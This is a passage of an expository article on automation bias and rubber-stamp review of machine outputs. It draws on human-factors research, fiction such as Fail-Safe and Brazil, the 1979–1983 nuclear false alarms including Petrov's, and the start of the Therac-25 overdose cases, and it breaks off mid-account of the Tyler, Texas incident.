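# Human-computer interfaces and over-trust in automated decisions

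## How people come to over-trust a machine's output, and what the interface has to do with it

Over-trust in automation means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It matters most where software recommends a decision and a person must approve it before it takes effect, an arrangement usually called a human in the loop. That person, called the reviewer here, is there to catch the machine's mistakes. A reviewer might be a loan officer looking at a credit score or a radiologist looking at a scan that software has already marked. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have found that reviewers often miss these mistakes, partly because of the interface. The interface is everything through which a person sees and acts on a system's output: the display and its wording, the order in which things appear, the defaults, the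 controls and the time allowed.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulator trials in which pilots over-trusted a false fire alarm. The pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers had programmed the crew-alerting system, which announces engine trouble, to report a nonexistent engine fire. During preparation, they had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

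Those pilots showed automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output and discount evidence against it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' 1998 study of pilots in computerised cockpits, *Automation Bias*, traced it to a shortcut in which people rely on the machine's cue instead of looking and thinking. This leads to commission errors, where people do something wrong because the system advised it, such as shutting down a healthy engine. It also leads to omission errors, where people miss a problem, such as a falling oil gauge, because the system did not flag it.

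Automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, is reduced checking of a system that has usually worked. It concerns how a person's attention changes over weeks or years, whereas automation bias concerns how the person responds to a particular output. Either can lead to rubber-stamping, which is approving outputs without any check that could have changed the decision. Rubber-stamped decisions may be right nearly every time if the machine is, but the person's approval adds nothing to them.

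### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why a person whose job is to check a machine may be unable to do it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial process plants. In her account, the designer regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator still has to do whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate, watch the automatic system for faults, and take over when it fails.

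Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth adjustments, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. After a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Their knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills.

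The operator also loses track of the current state of the process. People who ran a plant manually might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to step in suddenly acts on far less information. Experiments on vigilance going back to 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. So an alarm has to monitor the process, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

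Bainbridge's most serious irony is that the plant installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator must now judge whether it is doing the job properly. She called this "an impossible task". The computer weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, so nobody can follow its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions in the first place, it is a weak standard for accepting them.

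Automatic controls may hide a fault by correcting for it, so that no trend shows until the fault is beyond control. A display that is ideal for normal operation may also hide the start of a problem. Lisanne Bainbridge concluded in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a pace they can follow, even where a more efficient method exists.

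Her paper is an argument based on other people's studies, and the operator she describes may have to take manual control of a running plant. A clerk who approves benefit claims doesn't have to do that, but the points about knowledge and attention still apply. The point about the impossible task applies only where the reviewer has nothing to go on beyond the machine's own data and rules. A reviewer who can consult a more reliable instrument, or something the machine has not seen, is in a much better position.

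### Too much reliance and too little

People also err by ignoring machines that are right. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field its terms for both errors. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions, while disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See (2004) give an example of each in *Trust in Automation*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, so the mills lost part of the benefit.

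False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley blamed designers who set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks. A detector that catches 99% of faults and sounds falsely in only 1% of healthy cases will still produce about ten false alarms for every real one. Operators who learn to ignore it are responding sensibly to what they have seen, but they will ignore the real alarm too.

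Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for automating a task without regard for the effect on the people who work with the automation. Those people are left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do, much as Bainbridge described. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

### The cockpit and laboratory experiments

An early experiment in *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) gave pilots the same simulated engine emergency to compare ways of presenting a procedure. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), 75% of pilots with an automated checklist followed its mistaken advice to shut down an engine that was not on fire, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same error.

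In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes a larger laboratory test that she, Mosier and a colleague published in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight short trials on a simple simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button as they passed points on a map, and pressed others when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction six times.

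Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions (65%), although an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted every one.

Overall, students with the aid still did better, responding correctly to 88.7% of all events, compared with 83.7% for those without it. But the aid alone was right 88% of the time, so adding a person with access to perfect instruments improved on it by less than one percentage point.

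In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tried several ways of getting people to check. Three had no effect on errors: adding the word "Verify" to each instruction, telling students that they must verify, and seating a second crew member beside them. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error obeyed 2.59 false instructions out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the teaching did not reduce omission errors.

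Professionals, who have more at stake than students in a laboratory, also over-trust automation. In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than less experienced ones. Pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more.

Researchers disagree about whether people rely too much on a machine to save effort or because they overestimate the machine. Skitka's results support the first explanation, at least for her task. The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was really 94%, both for announcing events and for giving correct instructions. Those who reported that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. If effort is the main cause, the interface matters a great deal, because it largely determines how much effort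 checking takes.

### Features of the interface that matter

When an interface shows the machine's recommendation before reviewers have formed a view, they use it as the starting point for judging everything they see afterwards. Some designs instead make people record their own answer before the machine's appears. This is one form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think first.

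The default determines what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If a recommendation takes effect unless somebody objects within a set time, the outcome is the same whether the reviewer agreed with it or never looked at it. A pre-selected "approve" button is a milder version of the same design.

Disagreeing with a machine usually takes more effort than agreeing with it. In *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment with 2,784 participants, people checked figures that an AI had extracted from company emissions reports, and could either accept or flag each one. Requiring an explanation or correction for one option is enough to tilt such a choice towards the other. Disagreement may also carry risks outside the interface. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools could predict behaviour but preferred to use them because doing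 so reduced their own professional risk. They also cite American doctors who could be sanctioned as "overprescribers" if they departed from the recommendations of NarxCare, a prescription-monitoring system. These people go along with the machine because disagreeing is risky for them, and they may not trust it at all.

Reviewers lose attention when they answer many prompts that nearly all deserve a yes, as users of AI coding agents now do. This is called approval fatigue. Time pressure had a different effect in an experiment with pathologists by Rosbach and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss. It made the errors that came from following wrong AI advice larger, but not more frequent.

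An alert can describe a condition, such as "Engine 2 temperature high," and leave the diagnosis to the pilot, or it can prescribe an action, such as "Shut down engine 2." A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found more automation bias with aids that recommend specific actions than with aids that only support analysis. It also found more bias when the system doesn't show users how confident it is in each case. If a screen displays guesses and near-certainties in the same way, the reviewer can't tell which ones to check more closely.

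General warnings that a machine can err are a poor way to prevent over-trust. In work by Dzindolet and colleagues, participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had, yet an explanation of why it might err raised their trust in it.

A system can also hold evidence that the screen doesn't show. Bainbridge advised against making operators switch between displays to find the information they need for one decision. Each extra click adds to the work of checking the machine's answer, which makes accepting it relatively easier.

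The interface is only one cause of over-trust. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the problem to users and organisations as well as technical design. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that research on modern AI at work remains limited, so much of what designers know comes from older, simpler machines.

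### The arithmetic of review

Whether a reviewer improves on the machine depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the system's error rate. Let *h* be the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the false override rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. If every justified override leads to the right answer, the errors that remain are the wrong outputs that got through plus the right outputs that the reviewer spoiled:

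final error = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The override rate, the share of all outputs that reviewers change or reject, is *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override, and *f* is the share of correct outputs that they override. Organisations can measure this rate easily, but it is a poor guide to quality. If a system is wrong in 5% of 10,000 cases, it produces 500 wrong outputs.

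| Reviewer | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs overturned | Override rate | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 500 | 0 | 5% | 0% |
| Overrides 5% of cases at random | 25 | 475 | 5% | 9.5% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 5% |
| Catches 60%, overturns 2% of right outputs | 300 | 190 | 4.9% | 3.9% |

A reviewer who overrides every wrong output and no others has the same override rate as one who overrides the same number at random, but the random reviewer nearly doubles the error. A low override rate is more informative if the system's error rate is known. If reviewers override 1% of outputs and the system is wrong in 5%, they catch at most a fifth of its mistakes.

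Review beats approving everything when final error is below *e*. Subtracting *e* from both sides leaves (1 − *e*)*f* < *eh*, or

*h*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

At *e* = 5% the right-hand side is 19, so a reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one for the review to reduce the organisation's errors. At *e* = 1% the figure is 99. Reviewers therefore have to be better at telling wrong outputs from right ones as machines improve, but Bainbridge's reasoning suggests that they will be less practised.

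Skitka's first experiment fits the formula. The aid was wrong in 12 events out of 100, so the break-even ratio was 7.3. Her averages imply that students caught 47% of the wrong outputs and failed to respond correctly to 5.6% of the right ones, a ratio of 8.3. This was just above break-even, which is why their score was so close to what the aid would have scored alone.

The formula assumes that reviewers correct every wrong output they reject and that all errors do equal harm, but neither is always true. Reviewers sometimes replace a wrong output with another wrong answer, which raises the break-even ratio. If letting a wrong output through does *k* times as much harm as changing a right one to a wrong one, the ratio falls to (1 − *e*)/(*ke*). At *e* = 5% and *k* = 19, the ratio is 1, so the reviewer only has to do better than chance.

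### Whether deference is a bias at all

The same arithmetic supports an objection to the idea of automation bias. If a system is right 95% of the time and the reviewer cannot reach a ratio of 19, deferring to the system is the best available policy, so it seems odd to call that a bias.

Whether a reviewer should follow the machine depends largely on what the reviewer knows about the case. Suppose the reviewer's own reading of the evidence contradicts 90% of the machine's wrong outputs and 2% of its right ones. Over the 10,000 cases, 500 of which the machine gets wrong, the reading will contradict 450 wrong outputs and 190 right ones. The machine is therefore wrong in 70% of disagreements, and the reviewer should not follow it in those cases, despite its record. If the reading instead contradicts 10% of right outputs, the disagreements will include 450 wrong outputs and 950 right ones, and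 deferring to the machine is more likely to be correct. In the laboratory test the gauges were always right, so the aid's record could never justify following it when it contradicted them.

An aid's good record may still justify not checking it, if checking takes enough effort. But Skitka's students gained little from the attention they saved. Their joystick tracking was not significantly better than that of students without the aid, and they found the task just as hard.

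Jovchevski and colleagues, philosophers and engineers at Delft University of Technology, distinguish these two situations. In weak automation bias, people follow the machine without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. The researchers regard this as a kind of negligence. In strong automation bias, people consider the contrary evidence but follow the machine anyway, treating its judgement as more authoritative than their own. Their example is the pathology experiment, in which 28 experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates and replaced their own assessment with the AI's in 67 of them. The change improved the estimate in 29 cases and made a correct one wrong in 38.

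The experiment did not control for confidence, so the experts may have been unsure of themselves and reasonably sided with a system that had worked well for them. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is well placed when it matches what the system can do, regardless of a person's self-doubt. By this standard the pathologists lost slightly more than they gained, but chance could have produced a split of 38 to 29.

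Their other answer is stronger. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, but isn't very confident. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data includes few people with gig-economy incomes, but defers anyway because the system has generally been accurate. The officer's low confidence doesn't justify deferring, because the system's general record is the wrong evidence for an applicant of this type.

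In a trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues, players judged whether a partner would cooperate and then received advice. Among players who had thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% of the control group chose to cooperate, compared with 44% of those given advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. The AI label led people to act against their own reading of the evidence. Self-doubt alone doesn't easily explain this, because it should have made them listen to the expert as well.

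Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong automation bias does harm beyond producing wrong answers. It interferes with reviewers' autonomy, since people who act on an output they have reason to reject are no longer guided by their own beliefs, and over time they may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide. It also compromises a duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high. The error formula cannot capture that duty, which could be breached even when deference happens to produce fewer mistakes.

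They do accept deference where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that people cannot verify in a reasonable time. They also consider a person biased only if the contrary evidence was within practical reach of someone with the expertise the role requires. If the screen design or workload put that evidence out of reach, the reviewer who approved a wrong output was not showing automation bias, and the fault lies with how others arranged the work.

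## Obedience to machines in fiction, and the nuclear false alarms it resembles

Novelists and film-makers described people who obey faulty machines decades before psychologists named automation bias. In the four works described here, which appeared between 1962 and 1985, somebody recognises a machine's mistake but struggles to stop it. Later in that period, American and Soviet warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks, and the officers on duty rejected the reports. The real cases ended differently mostly because of what the officers could check and whom they could tell.

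### Four stories about machines that nobody stops

Gordon R. Dickson's 1965 short story "Computers Don't Argue" consists of letters and official records. Walter Child returns a damaged $4.98 copy of Kipling's *Kim* to his book club. The club sends him Robert Louis Stevenson's *Kidnapped* instead and keeps billing him. The debt passes to a collection agency and then to a small-claims court, which orders him to pay $15.66. The sum and the statute number are swapped on the court's punched card, so the next office treats the case as a violation of Statute 1566. No such statute exists, so the office changes the number to 1567, which covers kidnapping. The record now describes the kidnapping of a child named Robert Louis Stevenson. A judge asks whether the victim was harmed and learns only that Stevenson is dead. The court has no trial transcript, so it relies on the computer record and sentences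 Child to death. The governor pardons him, but a routing error delays the pardon until it is too late.

Everyone who handles the case sees a card or printout that looks complete. When the office finds an impossible statute number, it repairs the record, which removes the best clue that something has gone wrong. Child's lawyer believes him, and the prison warden offers to let him escape, but neither can change the record.

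In *Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler that Sidney Lumet filmed in 1964, an equipment fault sends an attack order to a group of American bombers. The crews see a valid code on a cockpit device and try to confirm it by radio, but Soviet jamming blocks the call, and they fly on towards Moscow. Once the jamming stops, their rules require them to ignore any spoken recall, even from the president, because an enemy could imitate his voice. In the film, the lead pilot's wife pleads with him over the radio, and he treats her voice as a trick too. The attack destroys Moscow, and the president has New York bombed to convince the Soviet leaders that it was an accident. The crews check the order exactly as their training requires. The rule against spoken recalls is a reasonable defence against forged orders, but its designers did not allow for a valid code that nobody had decided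 to send.

John Badham's film *WarGames* (1983) opens with a surprise drill in which missile officers receive what looks like a real launch order. One officer won't turn his key without first speaking to somebody. More than a fifth of the crews fail to launch, so the Air Force removes the officers from the silos and connects the missiles to a computer. Every refusal counts as a failure, so the drill measures obedience and cannot show whether an officer would refuse a false order. A teenager then breaks into the computer and starts what he takes for a game, and its simulated Soviet attack fills the screens at the American warning centre with missile tracks that look just like real ones. The computer's designer persuades the general in charge to wait, and bases that the Soviet missiles should already have destroyed answer the telephone. The computer then tries to launch the American missiles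 by itself, and stops only after simulating every nuclear war it can and finding no winner.

In Terry Gilliam's *Brazil* (1985), an insect falls into a printer and changes one letter on an arrest warrant, so the warrant for Tuttle, a suspected terrorist, names Buttle instead. Police seize Buttle at home and give his wife a receipt. He dies under interrogation because the interrogators use Tuttle's file, which doesn't mention Buttle's weak heart. A neighbour tries to report the mistake, but officials send her from desk to desk for the right stamp and then begin to treat her as a suspect. When the ministry finds its error, officials worry mainly about how to refund the widow for the interrogation.

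### The test data of November 1979

By the late 1970s the United States detected missile attacks with satellites, which looked for the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars, which tracked the missiles themselves. The information went to four command posts. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, analysed all of it. The other three were the Pentagon's command centre, its backup in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that satellites and the newest radars for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four posts. Officers outside NORAD therefore had two displays of a submarine attack, one straight from the sensors and one from NORAD's computers.

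They would not have had long to compare them. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine would take less. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The fullest early account is in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House file containing a memo to Carter from his defense secretary, Harold Brown. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff did not immediately recognise the attack as false and began the procedures for a mass raid. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, an emergency call among senior officers that ranks one level below a conference with the president. But within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon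 had noticed that something was wrong. The satellites showed no launches and the radars showed no submarine missiles, though both systems were working normally. By Brown's account, the officers conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

By then, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. Kimball (2019), the director of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces had also gone on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any increased alert for nuclear forces. Brown's memo was written much closer to the event, though he was also defending his department.

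The false alarm happened when NORAD was testing software with a simulated Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning display. The National Security Archive says the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, distorts what happened. According to the Space Force, the test represented a third world war and was supposed to run on an off-line backup system. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. They had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the Air Force built a test centre away from Cheyenne Mountain after the alarm, for $16 million.

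Accounts also disagree about what NORAD had concluded eight minutes after the data appeared. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports an assessment that no attack was under way. According to a headline on a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded that an attack *was* under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's memo. Even people in the White House had trouble establishing the facts. Notes in the State Department's document collection *National Security Policy* record that Carter called the incident "a serious mistake" and complained that Brown had not told him at once. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, called Brown's explanation "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and wanted a plain statement of what had happened.

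### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD kept its lines to the other command posts open by sending them a constant stream of messages. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May 1980 a 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The analysis computers were working properly and NORAD's own screens looked normal. NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending, so its staff could not see that it was reporting an attack to the other posts.

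The first error, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that officers immediately recognised it as an anomaly and took no action. The second, more serious error began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. Within about two minutes, SAC's duty controller nevertheless ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. A little later SAC's screen showed land-based missiles, and later still the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles that SAC's did not.

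Hart and Goldwater interviewed Air Force staff and found that personnel at all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were false. The direct displays from the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow any sequence a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The fault's randomness helped. If the chip had sent the same plausible figure to every post, staff would have had only the blank sensor displays as evidence against it.

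The staff had more trouble ending the incident than recognizing that the warning was false. More than 20 minutes after the first warning, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater describe this as a way to close the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference triggers protective measures, which in this case included launching the Pacific Command's airborne command post. The aircraft took off after officers had judged the warning false, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

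NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on the afternoon of 6 June the false warning returned. SAC's crews started their engines again, although the staff had seen almost identical data three days earlier. A software change meant to recognise the error did not immediately do so. GAO lists a second threat assessment conference that day, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written the same day, reports that the staff stopped the alarm before it reached that level.

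Nobody exercised much judgement in the part of the response that started the bombers' engines. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack, so one line on one display was enough. In a memo published by the National Security Archive, Brown called the engine starts a precaution that crews often practised and pointed out that nothing irreversible had happened. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the precaution was prudent, because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape. SAC still changed the instruction afterwards, so that under most conditions the duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct data from the sensors before alerting anybody. NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings to test the lines and gave its staff a display of its outgoing messages, so that they could see evidence that an alarm was false.

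Brzezinski's part in these events is often misdated. Robert Gates, who had worked for the National Security Council, wrote in a memoir that an aide woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because that alarm began just before 2:30 a.m. in Washington, and 2,200 is the kind of number that a chip writing 2s over zeros would produce.

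Officials and critics drew different lessons from the alarms. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had not been close to nuclear war at all, because people had correctly judged what the machines got wrong. In testimony to Congress in 1985, GAO officials said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, doubted that officials could count on the same result in worse conditions. He argued that a false alarm during real Soviet missile tests, or at a time of serious tension with Moscow, might have made officers launch the bombers. The record supports the senators on what happened in June 1980, but one success in a calm month does little to answer Sagan's objection about cases that have not happened yet.

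### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

The most famous false alarm came when relations between the Soviet Union and the United States were very bad. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. A siren sounded and a red panel lit up with the word "launch". The computer rated the report's reliability at the highest level. It then reported four more launches, and the panel changed to warn of a missile strike.

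Petrov had fewer ways to check the warning than the Americans did. Ground radars could not detect missiles from the United States until they rose above the horizon, many minutes after launch. He told the BBC in 2013 that operators who watched the satellite data separately had seen no missiles, but that they were a support service and the protocol required him to base his decision on the computer. No rule limited how long he could take, but waiting left the Soviet leaders less time. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. According to a 1999 interview in The Washington Post, he decided about five minutes after the siren. He then had to wait for the radars, which also showed no missiles.

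Geoffrey Forden, a physicist who studied the Russian satellites, explained in *Reducing a Common Danger* (2001) that sunlight caused the alarm. The satellite, the sun and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight towards the sensor. The computer had correctly processed a misleading signal, so checking the computer for faults would not have helped Petrov.

Petrov gave several reasons for his decision over the years. He told The Washington Post that people do not start a war with only five missiles, and he also spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut". He distrusted the system because it was new. He told the BBC that the warning had seemed suspiciously strong because it had passed through nearly 30 levels of checks very quickly. But he also said he had never been sure he was right and had put his chances at about even, so some of the tidier reasoning may have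 come later. He believed his civilian education had helped, and that colleagues trained only as soldiers would have reported an attack.

Petrov probably had less influence over the outcome than he is given in popular accounts, which often credit him with saving the world. He could not launch anything. He reported to a chain of commanders that ended with the political leadership, and according to The Washington Post, an alert went to the general staff automatically before he had judged whether it was real. In 2006 the Russian mission to the United Nations stated that neither Russia nor the United States would even consider using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single system. The Russian government has an obvious interest in that claim, but it matches how American officers behaved in 1979 and 1980. However, Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied both countries' command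 systems, thought that Soviet leaders would have chosen to retaliate if they had heard that an attack had begun and had a couple of minutes to decide.

Petrov was one of several checks, though an important one. Other people would still have had to act on a report of an attack, and the radars might have shown in time that it was false. But if he had confirmed the computer's warning, those people would have received it with an expert's endorsement when many of them expected the worst, and nobody can say how they would have responded.

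### Why the officers caught the errors

The American officers could check the sensors through direct lines, so they did not have to work out whether NORAD's computers were reasoning correctly, a task Bainbridge thought impossible. The lines carried the same kind of information by a different route, so neither the test data nor the chip could alter it. Without them, officers at SAC would have had only what NORAD told them and the display of NORAD's messages, and would have had to decide which was wrong.

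The officers also had good reason to doubt any report of a surprise attack. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 3,703 routine conferences about events such as natural heat sources or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. None of these events or possible threats was an attack. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that equipment faults produced false information two or three times a year.

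A rough calculation, in which the other figures are invented, shows how much this expectation of peace could affect whether a warning should be believed. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000 and that the display would certainly report it. False reports from faulty equipment would then outnumber real ones by about 670 to 1. In a severe crisis, the chance of attack might rise to 1 in 100 a day, and the odds that a report was true would be about three to two. Now suppose that the direct sensors would miss a real mass attack only once in 100 times. If they showed nothing, the probability that the attack was real would fall below 2%, even in the crisis. The sensors would therefore remain a useful check when peace could no longer be assumed. A 2% chance of nuclear attack may still be enough to justify starting a bomber's engines, but it is nowhere near enough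 to justify launching a missile.

How strange an output looks depends on the fault. The 1979 simulation looked realistic because NORAD had written it to test software for a real attack, and its staff took it seriously at first. The random 2s of 1980 made little sense as a Soviet plan. Petrov's five missiles looked strange only to someone who had thought about how a nuclear war would begin, and the computer had no way to flag the pattern as new.

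Officers could also raise doubts. The conference calls let command posts compare what they saw, and an officer who thought the data were wrong could tell the others before anyone took the next step. Petrov had a telephone and the standing to call an alarm false, although the protocol did little to encourage this. When his superiors later reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log during the incident, he replied that he had had a phone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

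These successes measure only half of the reviewers' performance. Every report of a mass attack was false, so an officer who rejected all of them would have had a perfect catch rate. The false override rate, the share of real attacks that the officers would have dismissed, is unknown because there was never a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed this problem. They had found "an air of confusion" after the June alarm and asked whether the staff could have dealt with a real attack if an enemy had first fed stray data into the system. If officers had been more willing to dismiss the display, the false alarms would have been shorter, but such an attack would have been more dangerous.

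### What the stories get right and what they leave out

An error can gain authority as it moves between offices, as it does in the stories. In Dickson's story, the offices' records agree only because each office copied the previous one's, so their agreement is no evidence that they are true. In the false alarms of 1980, by contrast, the command posts received different numbers, and the disagreement revealed the fault. If NORAD had sent the same wrong number to all of them, three matching screens would have looked like confirmation even though the number came from a single chip.

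These stories are also right about the lack of any channel for objections. The neighbour in *Brazil* has better evidence than anyone in the ministry, but the ministry has no form for reporting it. Similarly, SAC's original instruction told its duty officer what to do on any sign of an attack, but not what to do if he didn't believe the sign. *Fail-Safe* raises a harder problem than the stupidity of the officials in *Brazil*, because it shows that a rule can close the channel for a good reason. If an organisation lets anyone halt an order with a phone call, impostors can more easily halt orders too.

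The idea in *WarGames* of removing the people who might refuse to launch resembles a real design. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system for retaliating after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Under conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. According to the National Security Archive, Blair was uneasy about leaving launch orders to so few people with so much automation. Perimeter kept people in the loop, but they would have been cut off from almost everyone who could have told them the signals were wrong.

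The fiction mostly leaves out the long run of correct outputs that makes people trust a machine. The audience of *Brazil* sees the insect fall into the printer, so it knows which warrant is wrong before any official has touched it. An official who handled warrants for a living would see hundreds of accurate ones, with nothing to distinguish the wrong one. The nuclear officers were in an unusual position too, because experience had taught them that reports of an attack were false. Most people who review a machine's decisions learn from experience that the machine is usually right, and the errors they have to catch seldom look as odd as an attack with only five missiles.

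## The Therac-25 radiation machine and its error messages

Operators of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, came to believe from daily experience that its alarms were harmless. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine is known to have given massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died from the effects. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the cases from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. No official body investigated the accidents as a whole, and little is known about how the manufacturer wrote the software, so some causes remain uncertain.

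### Software in place of interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, sold the Therac-25 to five hospitals in the United States and six in Canada. The machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter made the X-ray beam uniform. The filter absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much electron current. A turntable moved the right equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. If the machine fired the stronger current with the wrong equipment in place, the patient would receive an enormous dose.

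Manufacturers had traditionally guarded against this with interlocks, electromechanical devices that keep the beam off unless the parts are in position. The earlier Therac-20 had them, along with separate circuits that monitored the beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the number.

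### Tyler, Texas, 21 March 1986

A man came to the East Texas Cancer Center for his ninth treatment after surgery to remove a tumour from his back. His prescription was 180 rads of electrons. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical single treatment is about 200 rads. The operator, who was experienced and typed fast, sat at a terminal outside the shielded treatment room. She typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most patients received X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen showed the settings as "verified" and the beam as ready, so she pressed B to turn on the beam.

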